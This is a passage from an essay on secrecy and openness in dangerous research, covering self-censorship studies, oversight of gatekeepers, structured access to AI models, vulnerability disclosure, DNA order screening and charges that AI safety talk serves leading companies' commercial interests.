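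Supporters of open-weight AI models object to leaving control of a model with the company that trained it. A company that keeps the weights private decides who may use the model, and can raise the price, change the rules or withdraw the service. Outsiders can study the model's faults only as far as the company lets them. Once the weights are published, a university or a small business can run the model without the company's permission.

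But openness doesn't distribute power evenly either. Anybody can download open weights, but the owner of a large data centre can run many more copies than a student with a laptop. Publishing a simple recipe for killing millions would give its worst reader more power over strangers than most gatekeepers have. Defenders of restriction can also argue that a court or an outside auditor could examine a secret without publishing it. Bok's argument is therefore strongest against gatekeepers who keep both the secret and the only record of how they have handled it.

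### A community can lose track of its own reasons

Secrecy may also harm well-meaning people who practise it. Some biosecurity researchers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have described this in their own field. Senior people avoid discussing specific threats for fear of creating information hazards, and they disagree about what counts as one. Newcomers therefore can't learn the reasons for the field's priorities, and many defer to a short list of projects that everybody considers safe to mention, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

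Silence about the worst pandemics can make it harder to prepare for them, for example by stockpiling protective equipment. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. That excludes storage, and the respirators would last only about five years. To decide whether they are worth buying, a government would need to know how bad the worst pandemics might be and why ordinary masks would fail in them, but advocates of stockpiling feel unable to discuss those details. One professor who broadly sympathised with the movement could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

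This account comes from a few insiders and includes no measurements. A grantmaker in the field replied that much of the silence had other causes, including lack of time, relations with donors and concern about publicity.

Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) studied self-censorship in science generally, and more systematically. For *Forbidden Knowledge*, they interviewed 41 of the 95 researchers they approached about work that they or their colleagues had avoided. They drew names at random from leading American university departments in five fields, including microbiology and sociology, and from federally funded drug and alcohol researchers. Nearly half of the interviewees felt constrained by formal rules, but the group felt more affected by unwritten ones. Some 42% said that critics had targeted their own work. Several had chosen to study mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal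 rights activists.

The sample was small, and Kempner, Perlis and Merz deliberately chose subjects likely to cause controversy, so their percentages don't apply to scientists in general. They had first planned a survey to measure how often researchers avoid a topic, but gave it up after ten pilot interviews. Few people could easily recall a study they had decided not to do, which makes the missing research hard to count.

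Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied how researchers responded to a political threat to their funding. In 2003, members of Congress attacked several federal health grants, most of them for research on sexual behaviour. A congressional staffer then mistakenly sent the funding agency a much longer list, which named 157 researchers. The agency defended all the grants and withdrew none. Even so, of the 82 researchers who answered Kempner's survey (about half of those she asked), 51% said they now removed provocative words from their applications. One now wrote "women at risk" instead of "sex workers". And 24% had changed the research itself by reframing or dropping studies.

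Pressure also comes from other academics. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark et al., 2023) concludes that censorship motivated by concern about harm is common. It cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which 9% to 25% of academics and 43% of doctoral students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings.

Almost all of this evidence concerns politics and public disapproval rather than weapons, so we can't use it to estimate how much useful work a ban on dangerous experiments would discourage. But it does suggest that people may stay well away from a boundary even when the authorities never punish anyone for crossing it.

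An advocate of restriction could use the same findings to argue for formal rules. If researchers abandon harmless work because they can only guess what others will tolerate, a short published list of prohibited experiments might leave them freer. Kempner, Perlis and Merz say that the biases formal rules introduce are relatively transparent and that politics can change them, while unwritten constraints leave few traces. Some self-restraint is also welcome, as when one of their interviewees said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen".

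An attacker can also use a precise list of forbidden subjects to learn where to look. If the authorities keep the list vague, researchers again have to guess what is forbidden. Clear rules can reduce self-censorship about broad and familiar categories, such as making a virus more contagious, but they can't do much to reduce it for dangers that the rule-makers would rather not mention.

### What defenders of openness concede

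Few defenders of openness want to publish everything. Mill thought that newspapers should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish a speaker who said so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Polanyi defended journal referees who reject implausible papers. He called this "censorship" and accepted that it would sometimes suppress original work. But he asked referees to judge whether a paper is sound, not whether it is dangerous. In a footnote he later added to his essay, Merton wrote that the explosion at Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of science.

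Working scientists make similar concessions. Kempner, Merz and Bosk report that 28 of their 41 interviewees agreed that scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal, moral and social implications. But 23 agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how they do it, so at least ten must have agreed with both statements. In 2003, a group of leading journals also accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits.

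*Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2012) calls openness one of the most important principles of inquiry but lists several good reasons for secrecy, including national and international security. According to King's review, *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, Bok similarly thinks that some secrecy in science is inevitable, but that the public must be able to debate the reasons for it. This would allow people to withhold a recipe as long as they explain why in general terms.

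Mill proposed that sellers of poison label it and record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He opposed a ban because most buyers have innocent purposes, and he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because certificates would be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. A register would help the police trace a murderer without restricting what people could learn about chemistry. It would be much less useful against a weapon that could kill millions, because the police would arrive too late. It also wouldn't work for published facts, since nobody can record everyone who learns them. A company that offers a dataset or an AI model through a controlled service can record who uses it and for what, but its users then have to trust the company with those records.

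## The case for gatekeepers who answer to others

Some people accept that a few findings should stay secret but don't trust anyone to keep them without supervision. They point out that courts can already overrule the police, and that hospitals don't leave surgeons to investigate their own mistakes. Gatekeepers also make mistakes and have interests, they argue, so somebody else should be able to review and reverse decisions to withhold knowledge.

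To judge whether a finding is too dangerous to publish, an inspector has to learn it. Outsiders can then check the inspector no better than they could check the gatekeeper. A second inspector would have to learn the secret too, so however many inspectors are added, the last one goes unchecked unless the finding becomes public.

Each extra inspector also makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5% with five people and about 39% with 50.

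In *Governance of dual-use research*, the bioethicist Michael Selgelid (2009) describes the mousepox experiment of 2001, which suggested a way to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Only someone who had the smallpox virus could use the method, so to judge the risk of publishing, a reviewer needed to know how likely terrorists were to obtain the virus, perhaps from old Soviet stocks. Any detailed information on that was classified, so scientists without security clearance could not make the judgement. Giving a few scientists clearance would have allowed only those few to make it.

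Whoever oversees a gatekeeper also needs oversight, and nobody has found a way to eliminate this problem. Several arrangements reduce it, mostly by giving outsiders something to check other than the secret.

### Representatives of the public

A society can decide which research to fund before anyone has a dangerous result to hide. In *Organizing Inquiry*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes a standard for such decisions, modelled on a family planning a free evening. The family members explain what they would like to do and why, learn about the options, and settle on a plan that none of them finds too unattractive. Kitcher rejects a simple majority vote on each project, which he calls "vulgar democracy", because voters who know little science would neglect important questions in favour of quick benefits.

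Kitcher imagines representatives of the public doing the same for science. They first learn what each line of research could achieve and revise their preferences accordingly. They explain these "tutored" preferences to each other and draw up a joint list of goals, voting only if they can't agree. Experts with no stake in the projects estimate how likely each one is to serve those goals. A neutral arbitrator turns the estimates into possible research programmes at different budgets, and the representatives choose one. The representatives also set moral limits on how scientists may work. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda, methods and applications match what these representatives would have chosen.

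A panel that decides which research should be done needs to see less secret information than one that reviews the results. It could discuss whether anyone should try to make bird flu more contagious without seeing instructions, because nobody would have written them yet. However, it would still have to hear what the experiment might reveal, and sometimes that idea is dangerous even without the instructions.

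The panel would also depend on scientists to educate its members. Kitcher's example is the Human Genome Project. Its champions told Congress that medical breakthroughs were coming, though most of the scientists cared more about basic biology. The champions did not mention that the first practical result would be many genetic tests, often for conditions doctors could do little about. People who want to run a risky experiment have the same reason to describe it favorably. Kitcher would disqualify experts with a personal stake, but he concedes that in the real world everyone competent to judge a project may have one.

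Somebody has to choose the representatives. Kitcher avoids this problem because his are imaginary. He supposes they reflect the mix of viewpoints in society, and he thinks a real discussion on that scale would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea". The practical task is to find institutions that reach roughly the same answers as the imagined discussion. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science*, objects that nobody can know what those answers are, so they can't guide real institutions. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, doubts that Kitcher's arguments, or the usual arguments for democracy, justify the ideal.

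Whoever appoints a real panel gains much of the power that the panel exists to check. A minister might pick sympathetic members. Choosing members by lottery prevents that, but a small panel can miss some groups entirely. If one citizen in ten belongs to a minority, a random panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including no one from that minority. With 40 members the chance falls to 1.5%, but 40 people have to keep the secret. If the work is classified, the agency that grants security clearances can also keep its critics off the panel.

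Selgelid considers the later stage, when scientists already have a dual-use result. He expects scientists to lean towards publishing and officials towards secrecy, and officials may not understand a paper's scientific value. When he wrote, American journals could consult a federal biosecurity board but did not have to ask for its advice or follow it. Selgelid doubts that this voluntary system was adequate, but he also fears government censorship. He wants to balance science and security without giving either absolute priority, and he wants ethicists to take a larger part in a debate that scientists and security experts have dominated. Ethicists might correct for the biases of the other two groups, though they would still need clearance to review a case like mousepox.

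Germany has faced the same choice. Salloch describes how the German Ethics Council recommended national legislation on dual-use research, while the national academy of sciences and the German Research Foundation preferred to extend the work of existing research ethics committees. Under the second plan, scientists would answer mainly to other scientists rather than to the law.

### A public record of what is secret

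In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University sets out a procedure for withholding dangerous results. When a researcher wants to withhold part of a study, a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert considers the request. A company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but it must still name an external reviewer if the study claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure. When a claim will help justify releasing an AI system, the decision goes to a standing body that keeps minutes, much like the boards that review medical experiments.

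The committee then completes and signs a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether a milder measure would be enough, such as cutting some details.
4. How much to release, from publication with cuts, through access for vetted outsiders, to a delayed release.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

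A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction, which puts the burden of proof on the person who wants secrecy.

Finally, the committee records the restriction in a public log without revealing the withheld material. The entry gives the basic reason for the restriction, the kind of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and the names of the people who signed.

Outsiders can learn a lot from such a log. Suppose a company records 30 restrictions in a year. Readers could see that 25 concern failed safety tests, that the same outside expert signed every one, or that ten review dates have passed without a review. They could ask the company to explain any of this without learning anything that would help an attacker. This would let them audit the gatekeeper's conduct even though they can't see the danger itself.

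Outsiders can also appeal on the grounds that a restriction is too broad, the committee wasn't independent enough, or the secrecy has outlasted its review date. A second committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must be new to it. This requirement is fairly weak because the other half may be judging their own earlier decision. The new members also have to read the secret, so the regress continues, though with different people whose names are on the record.

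A company that never convenes a committee leaves no entry in the log, and readers can't tell from a brief public reason whether the threat is realistic or invented. Attackers may also learn from an entry that there is something worth finding. The procedure doesn't specify who picks the outside expert, although a critic can contest the choice afterwards.

This procedure is part of a wider code of research practice, which Navaie describes as a proposal that nobody has yet validated. If only one laboratory adopted the code, it would take on burdens that its competitors avoid, so Navaie suggests that journals, funders and regulators should require it. None of the ten AI alignment papers in Navaie's pilot sample cited an independent check of its main claim, which suggests that such checks are uncommon now.

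### Using a model without having a copy

A sniffer dog can indicate that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, mentions the dog as an example of sharing one piece of information while keeping the rest private, and extends the idea to the use of AI models. An AI model is a file that people can copy as well as a tool they can use. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets other people use the tool through a service.

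Shevlane argues that the usual alternative, publishing some details and withholding others, works badly for practical knowledge. A hospital can release one fact about a patient and keep the others private, but a person who knows enough to use a technology for good normally knows enough to misuse it. When Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT, they withheld the final piece of code it needed to produce text because its replies were often offensive. People could do nothing with the chatbot until they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it.

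The provider of a service can draw finer distinctions. Besides monitoring use and closing accounts, it can limit how often people make requests and set different rules for different purposes. When OpenAI offered GPT-3, an early language model, it banned spam, treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, and judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A provider can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

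These powers give a provider unusual insight into what its users are doing. A researcher who studies the model's faults has to show the company which faults interest her, and a business may reveal its plans to a provider that later becomes a competitor. Shevlane says that providers can monitor use in ways that protect privacy, but he lists this among the areas that need more work.

He also accepts that structured access centralises power if developers make all the rules. He proposes that governments or independent bodies set them instead, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He doubts that open release would spread power evenly. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no say in how anyone else does. Some tools also favour people who are already powerful. If every shop sold handcuffs, the police would still benefit most, because the law allows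 them to make arrests.

Shevlane's reply weakens the claim that open release is automatically democratic, but it gives little reason to trust the people who would make the rules. He suggests, for example, that structured access could keep AI from governments that want it for political repression. That would be difficult if those governments decided who gets access.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access: open models for learning, registration for more capable research tools, and vetting for the most powerful systems. They compare three candidates for assigning models to the tiers. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independently verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow and rely on crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that works from published criteria and audits the developer's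 evidence. Outsiders could then check whether the criteria are sensible, even if they never see the model.

Structured access can also weaken the regress in another way, because an inspector can examine a model without receiving a copy. In one arrangement Shevlane describes, an outside researcher sends the developer a program for analysing the model's inner workings, and the developer runs it and returns the results. The researcher learns something about the model's safety but not how to rebuild it. But she has to trust the developer to run the program on the right model and send back all the results.

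### Secrets that expire

Secrecy is easier to supervise if it has an end date. Under coordinated disclosure, a common practice in computer security, a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally sets a deadline of 90 days. No inspector needs access to the secret, because everyone can eventually see what the flaw was and how long the maker took to fix it.

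The deadline for disclosing a software flaw exists because the maker doesn't bear all the harm caused by a late fix. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a software maker that chooses when to release a fix and a public body that chooses when to reveal the flaw. They found that the maker typically takes longer than is best for society, and that the public body can speed up the fix by shortening the period of secrecy.

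A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a fix costs the maker $1.6 million divided by the number of weeks it takes, so a four-week repair costs $400,000 and an eight-week repair costs $200,000. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers find it on their own and cost users $100,000 a week. If someone publishes the flaw before it is fixed, the losses rise to $500,000 a week. The maker bears a quarter of the users' losses, through lost sales and complaints, and chooses the repair time that costs it the least.

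| Rule | Fix arrives after | Cost of the fix | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 3.6 weeks | $0.45 million | $1.79 million | $2.24 million |
| Never publish | 8 weeks | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | $1 million |
| Publish after four weeks | 4 weeks | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |

The four-week deadline works because taking a fifth week would save the maker $80,000 in repair costs but add $125,000 to its share of the losses. If publication raised the losses to only $200,000 a week, the maker's share would be $50,000, less than the repair savings, and it would miss the deadline.

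AI is straining this system in two ways. It can help attackers find flaws that are still secret, which makes waiting more expensive, and it can help defenders find more flaws than anyone has time to repair, which makes each repair slower or more expensive. In the example, quadrupling the weekly losses cuts the ideal repair time from four weeks to two, while quadrupling the repair cost raises it to eight. If both happen together, the ideal time stays at four weeks, but the total cost rises from $0.8 million to $3.2 million. Changing the deadline can't lower that total, though more help with repairs might.

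A backlog of reported but unrepaired flaws also makes it harder to set deadlines for publishing them. Publishing every flaw on a strict deadline would give attackers a long list of unrepaired programs. But if deadlines are extended whenever maintainers are busy, careless makers will claim to be busy too.

In October 2026, coordinated disclosure ran into trouble with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. The developers had planned to announce the flaws and release the fixes together, but the flaws leaked a day early (Poireault, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, 2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had already recorded an attempt to exploit them,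 four days before the fixes came out.

Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes a worldwide rush to update servers after the fixes came out. Some operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all. Attackers hurried too, since anyone can compare a program's old and new code to find the flaw. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon after the release, while many servers still ran outdated versions. The secrecy ended earlier than planned, but it lasted long enough for the developers to have fixes ready within about a day of the leak.

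The developers handled a third flaw differently, making it public while its fix waited for a routine release. The PHP Foundation said this was because an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). Users could check their own settings in the meantime, but they had to take the foundation's word for how rare the dangerous combination was.

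A time limit on secrecy makes sense when the danger can be repaired before the limit ends. But a method for making a virus deadlier would be just as dangerous when the secrecy ended, unless someone had developed a vaccine by then.

### Screening orders for DNA

In 2002 researchers in New York reported that they had built a working polio virus from scratch. According to Selgelid, they followed a genetic sequence that was already on the internet and bought the matching DNA by mail order. By then nobody could have withdrawn the sequence, but the DNA supplier could have refused the order.

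Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and question the customer if they find a match. Shevlane regards this as an earlier practice similar to structured access, because customers get the product only after someone has checked their order. He also notes proposals to build similar controls into DNA-making machines as these become more common outside specialist companies.

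Customers who order synthetic DNA don't want a screening service to see their unpublished or valuable designs, and the list of hazards it checks for might guide an attacker. Cryptography makes it possible to check an order against the list without revealing either. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe such a system, SecureDNA, in *A System Capable of Verifiably and Privately Screening Global DNA Synthesis*.

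To illustrate the principle with small numbers, suppose a public formula turns one fragment of a customer's order into the number 3. The DNA company squares it and sends the result, 9, to the screening service. The service raises 9 to its own secret power, 4, and returns 6,561. The company then takes the square root to undo its own step, and gets 81. This is 3 to the power of 4, computed without the service seeing the 3 or the company seeing the 4. The service stores its hazards in the same scrambled form, so if 81 is among them, the fragment is on the list. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, but real systems use a kind of arithmetic that makes this impractical. They also split the secret power among several servers, so that no single operator has all of it.

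The company that makes the DNA still has to read the order, but the screening service doesn't, and neither the company nor the customer can read the list. Governments supply part of that list when they name the pathogens they control, and biosecurity specialists decide what else belongs on it. Encrypting the list also keeps others from scrutinizing those decisions. A laboratory can learn that its own order matched, but it can't check the other entries to see whether the specialists included harmless sequences or missed dangerous ones.

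A public log like Navaie's would help here. The specialists could publish the number of entries in each broad category, the rules for adding an entry and the names of the people who approved each one. A refused customer could appeal to reviewers who had no part in writing the entry. The reviewers would need to see the disputed sequence, but not the rest of the list.

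## The claim that safety talk protects leading AI companies

Public logs and outside reviewers can check a gatekeeper's behavior only after somebody has decided that there should be one. In AI, the companies that already control the most capable models make much of the case for restrictions. Critics suspect them of using talk of danger to protect their business, and often call this regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they should be governing. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more strictly, as a policy that harms the public interest and results from an industry's influence. By that definition, a company that persuades lawmakers to adopt a good rule has not engaged in capture, even if it profits.

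People often mix together three versions of this accusation. In the strategic version, companies deliberately exaggerate the danger to block their rivals. In the motivated version, they sincerely believe in the danger because it suits them to. In the structural version, the rules favour incumbents whatever anyone intends, so honest executives gain as much as cynical ones. A leaked memo could show that a company exaggerated on purpose, but no such memo would exist if the company believed its own warnings.

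In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Ben Thompson sets out the motivated version of the claim in full. He thinks Anthropic really believes that it alone worries enough about superintelligence, but calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that its policies also help its business. For example, Anthropic cited safety when it announced that it would keep records of all use of its Fable model for 30 days, even for business customers it had promised otherwise. Thompson suspects that if customers put up with this, the company will eventually train on the records. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents its self-serving decisions as good for users, though he adds that they often were.

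Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who champions open models, combines the motivated and structural versions. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), he discusses Anthropic's campaign against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling its models and wants the government to act. Lambert allows that the campaign may have begun with a genuine business concern, and he doesn't blame employees for absorbing a safety-minded culture when many of them stand to become very rich. But he calls the campaign regulatory capture because banning the accused companies' models would make Anthropic's products much more secure.

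### How safety rules can favour large companies

Some costs of obeying a rule are the same for every firm, so they burden small firms more. As an invented example, suppose a safety rule requires audits, paperwork and security staff costing $5 million a year, and every firm makes a 10% profit on its sales.

| | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the rule | $1 billion | $2 million |
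| Cost of complying | $5 million | $5 million |
| Profit after the rule | $995 million | Loss of $3 million |

The rule costs the large company 0.5 percent of its profit and puts the start-up out of business. If three such start-ups closed and the large company took over all their customers at the same margin, it would gain $6 million a year, more than the rule costs it.

Legal liability works differently, as the conservative columnist Erick Erickson points out in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). If firms had to pay damages equal to 1% of their sales, a company with $10 billion in sales would owe $100 million, and a start-up with $20 million in sales would owe $200,000. Erickson finds it telling that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for mandatory audits in a September 2026 essay but did not mention liability. However, damages are rarely proportional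 to sales. One serious accident could bankrupt a start-up, while a large company would survive it.

Amodei responds to the structural version by saying that lawmakers can exempt small firms. In a 2026 reply on X, he says that a California law Anthropic supported exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that Anthropic wants tougher tests for the most advanced models than for those catching up. In the example, such an exemption would save the start-up and leave the large company paying. A challenger that grew past $500 million in sales would have to comply, but the $5 million cost would be only a tenth of its profit. Firms that compete directly with the leaders need even less protection. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the argument about barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. An extra $5 million would raise the cost of such a run by only 0.5%.

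An exemption is less help to developers of powerful open-weight models, because their main obstacle may not be the cost of compliance. Anthropic says it does not want to ban open-weight models as a category, but wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. If the test includes whether the developer can cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous, only closed models could pass, however much the developers of open ones spent. That would favour closed companies even if nobody intended it to. Whether it would also harm the public depends on how dangerous the open models are.

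Licensing is a stronger barrier than compliance costs, because a newcomer who can afford those costs still needs permission. Wei and colleagues trace the classic theory to the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described established firms supporting strict rules that keep others out. Erickson's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which he says never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, uses credit-rating agencies as his example in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026). American regulators recognised three agencies in 1975 and never published criteria for joining the list, and 25 years later there were still three. A fourth agency could have tried to meet published criteria, so the example is stronger evidence against secret licensing standards than against standards in general.

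The economist Bruce Yandle explained how sincere people and selfish people come to support the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it, and the two groups never had to meet. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

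Erickson alleges a closer connection because some investors in Anthropic, such as Jaan Tallinn, also fund groups that campaign on AI safety. But Tallinn was funding research on extinction risks years before Anthropic existed, so his concern can't have begun with that investment. Yandle's story also doesn't settle whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

Calling a model too dangerous to release can also advertise it, because customers may conclude that it must be very good. Thompson sympathises with cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as advertising, because the company released a version of its Mythos model with safeguards two months after calling Mythos too dangerous for the public.

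Such advertising is risky because governments hear it too. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards, so its warnings were not the only possible cause. But a company that compares its product to a weapon gives officials a reason to treat it as one. Its rivals may benefit, as Riehl (2026) reports in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*.

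### Who makes the charge, and what they gain

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, popularized the strategic version of this claim in October 2023. He said that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competition from open-source models (Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he called licensing AI a "colossally dumb idea" but supported "thoughtful regulation". Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, which benefit from free models.

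In a post that DailyAI reproduces, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He told Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two other pioneers of the field, that they were "inadvertently helping" these companies, which in Yandle's terms makes them Baptists. Hinton, answering Ng's charge, said that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Meta had its own stake because it relied on open models to compete, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* notes. Meredith Whittaker, who made the advertising charge in the same dispute, had less to gain commercially. She runs the messaging app Signal, though she also advises an institute that campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

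The best early evidence for a commercial motive came from OpenAI itself. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that it had been wrong to publish its models openly and that doing so would one day be plainly unwise. But Fortune (2023) also quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". His remarks show that the company had both motives for no longer publishing its models openly, though someone secretly trying to disguise competition as safety would be unlikely to say this in an interview.

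In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

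Sacks had political and financial interests of his own. He was working to overturn state AI laws, and he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). He needed ethics waivers to make policy while keeping the investments. Sacks said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of other holdings and the job had cost him money.

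The charge spread in September 2026, after Amodei proposed in his essay that the leading companies slow down together and asked for government help with the antitrust problems this would raise. Sacks, who had left his post, told them to stop pretending they needed an exemption "so you can form a cartel". Gomez also used the word "cartel", though he said AI needs guardrails and that he does not downplay the risks. His company, Cohere, markets itself as an alternative to American providers, so he gains when customers distrust them. But he has been consistent, and Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*, quotes him making a similar complaint three years earlier, when he was already running the company.

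Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, is a more surprising critic because he has invested in Anthropic. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that he called what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of an oligopoly controlling policy. If such rules would make Anthropic richer, he was arguing against his own investment. But his firm also backs many other technology companies, some of which might prefer lighter rules.

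Commentators with different politics share this suspicion. On the anti-monopoly left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, states its view in the title of *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). The charge suits all of them politically, since the left-wing writers want tougher control of large companies and libertarians want less government. It also suits Lambert, who lists a thriving supply of open models among his goals in his newsletter, *Interconnects*.

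### What a motive changes

A claim can be true even if someone has a motive to make it. This applies to the critics as much as to the companies. Gomez's sales figures, for example, don't change what happened to the credit-rating agencies.

A speaker's motive affects how much weight a statement deserves when it is offered without evidence. Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous. An independent tester flags about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so when it flags a model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to 69%. A company that gains from alarm also flags about 90% of the dangerous models, but it flags about 60% of the safe ones, so the chance rises only to 27%. If the company flagged every model, the chance would stay at 20%.

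Evidence that others can check is equally credible whoever produces it, so Lambert's complaint that Anthropic shared "minimal technical evidence" about distillation matters more than his remarks about its employees' wealth. But a company that keeps a model closed controls who can test it and can publish the results that suit it. Lawmakers are poorly placed to correct for this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that they turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant companies supplying it have a stake in the outcome.

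Fear of AI may keep out the leading companies' rivals, but it also makes customers wary and invites rules that cost the leaders money, so it is unclear whether they gain from it. Most of the experts in the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues worried that the industry would get rules that were too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors in recent decades. However, the interviews date from early 2024, when one expert reasoned that AI developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products, and the leading companies now have large businesses to protect.

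### Predictions that separate the versions

A company can issue the same public warning for several reasons, so the most useful evidence of its motives is what it does when safety and profit conflict.

| What to look at | If companies exaggerate on purpose | If they believe what suits them | If their concern is sincere and well-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private discussion of the danger | Calmer than public statements | As worried as public statements | As worried as public statements |
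| A sound rule that burdens only the leaders | They work to weaken it | They find objections that they believe | They accept it |
| Good outside tests that clear a rival's model | They keep warning about it | They find fault with the tests | They drop the warning |
| A safety measure that costs them sales and doesn't hurt rivals | They avoid it | They put it off, with reasons | They adopt it |

The structural version of the claim needs a different test because it concerns the market, and it could be true even if every executive was sincere and every warning was accurate. If it is right, fewer new firms should appear after a safety rule takes effect than in similar places without one, and the leaders' share of sales should grow. Exempting small firms should reduce both effects.

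A company's conduct alone can't show whether its concern is well-founded, since it can be right or wrong about its models whether it is sincere or cynical. Independent testers have to find the danger, or accidents have to reveal it.

Self-deception is the hardest to detect because the people making each decision believe the reason they give for it. One sign would be a definition of danger that keeps expanding to cover competition. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June 2026 letter published by Ng's education company, accepts Anthropic's limits on using Fable for hacking or bioweapons but objects to its limits on building rival language models. Anthropic gave a safety reason for those limits too, saying that other developers might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Lambert suggests another test. He argues that if a model has a truly dangerous ability, a consistent company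 would stop letting customers query the model directly before it complained about anyone copying it.

Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, which fits none of the versions neatly. This pattern counts against sincere concern, but a company that wanted rules to block its rivals would support them in private too. The pattern better fits companies that want credit for favouring rules without having to obey them.

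Critics can face a similar test, since somebody who worries only about entrenching the leaders should welcome a rule that burdens closed companies and leaves open models alone. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that opponents of one such bill did not change their minds when they heard this. Some of them were asking what a hostile government could do with the law. Mowshowitz thinks that is a good question, but it concerns the state abusing its power, not companies capturing the state.

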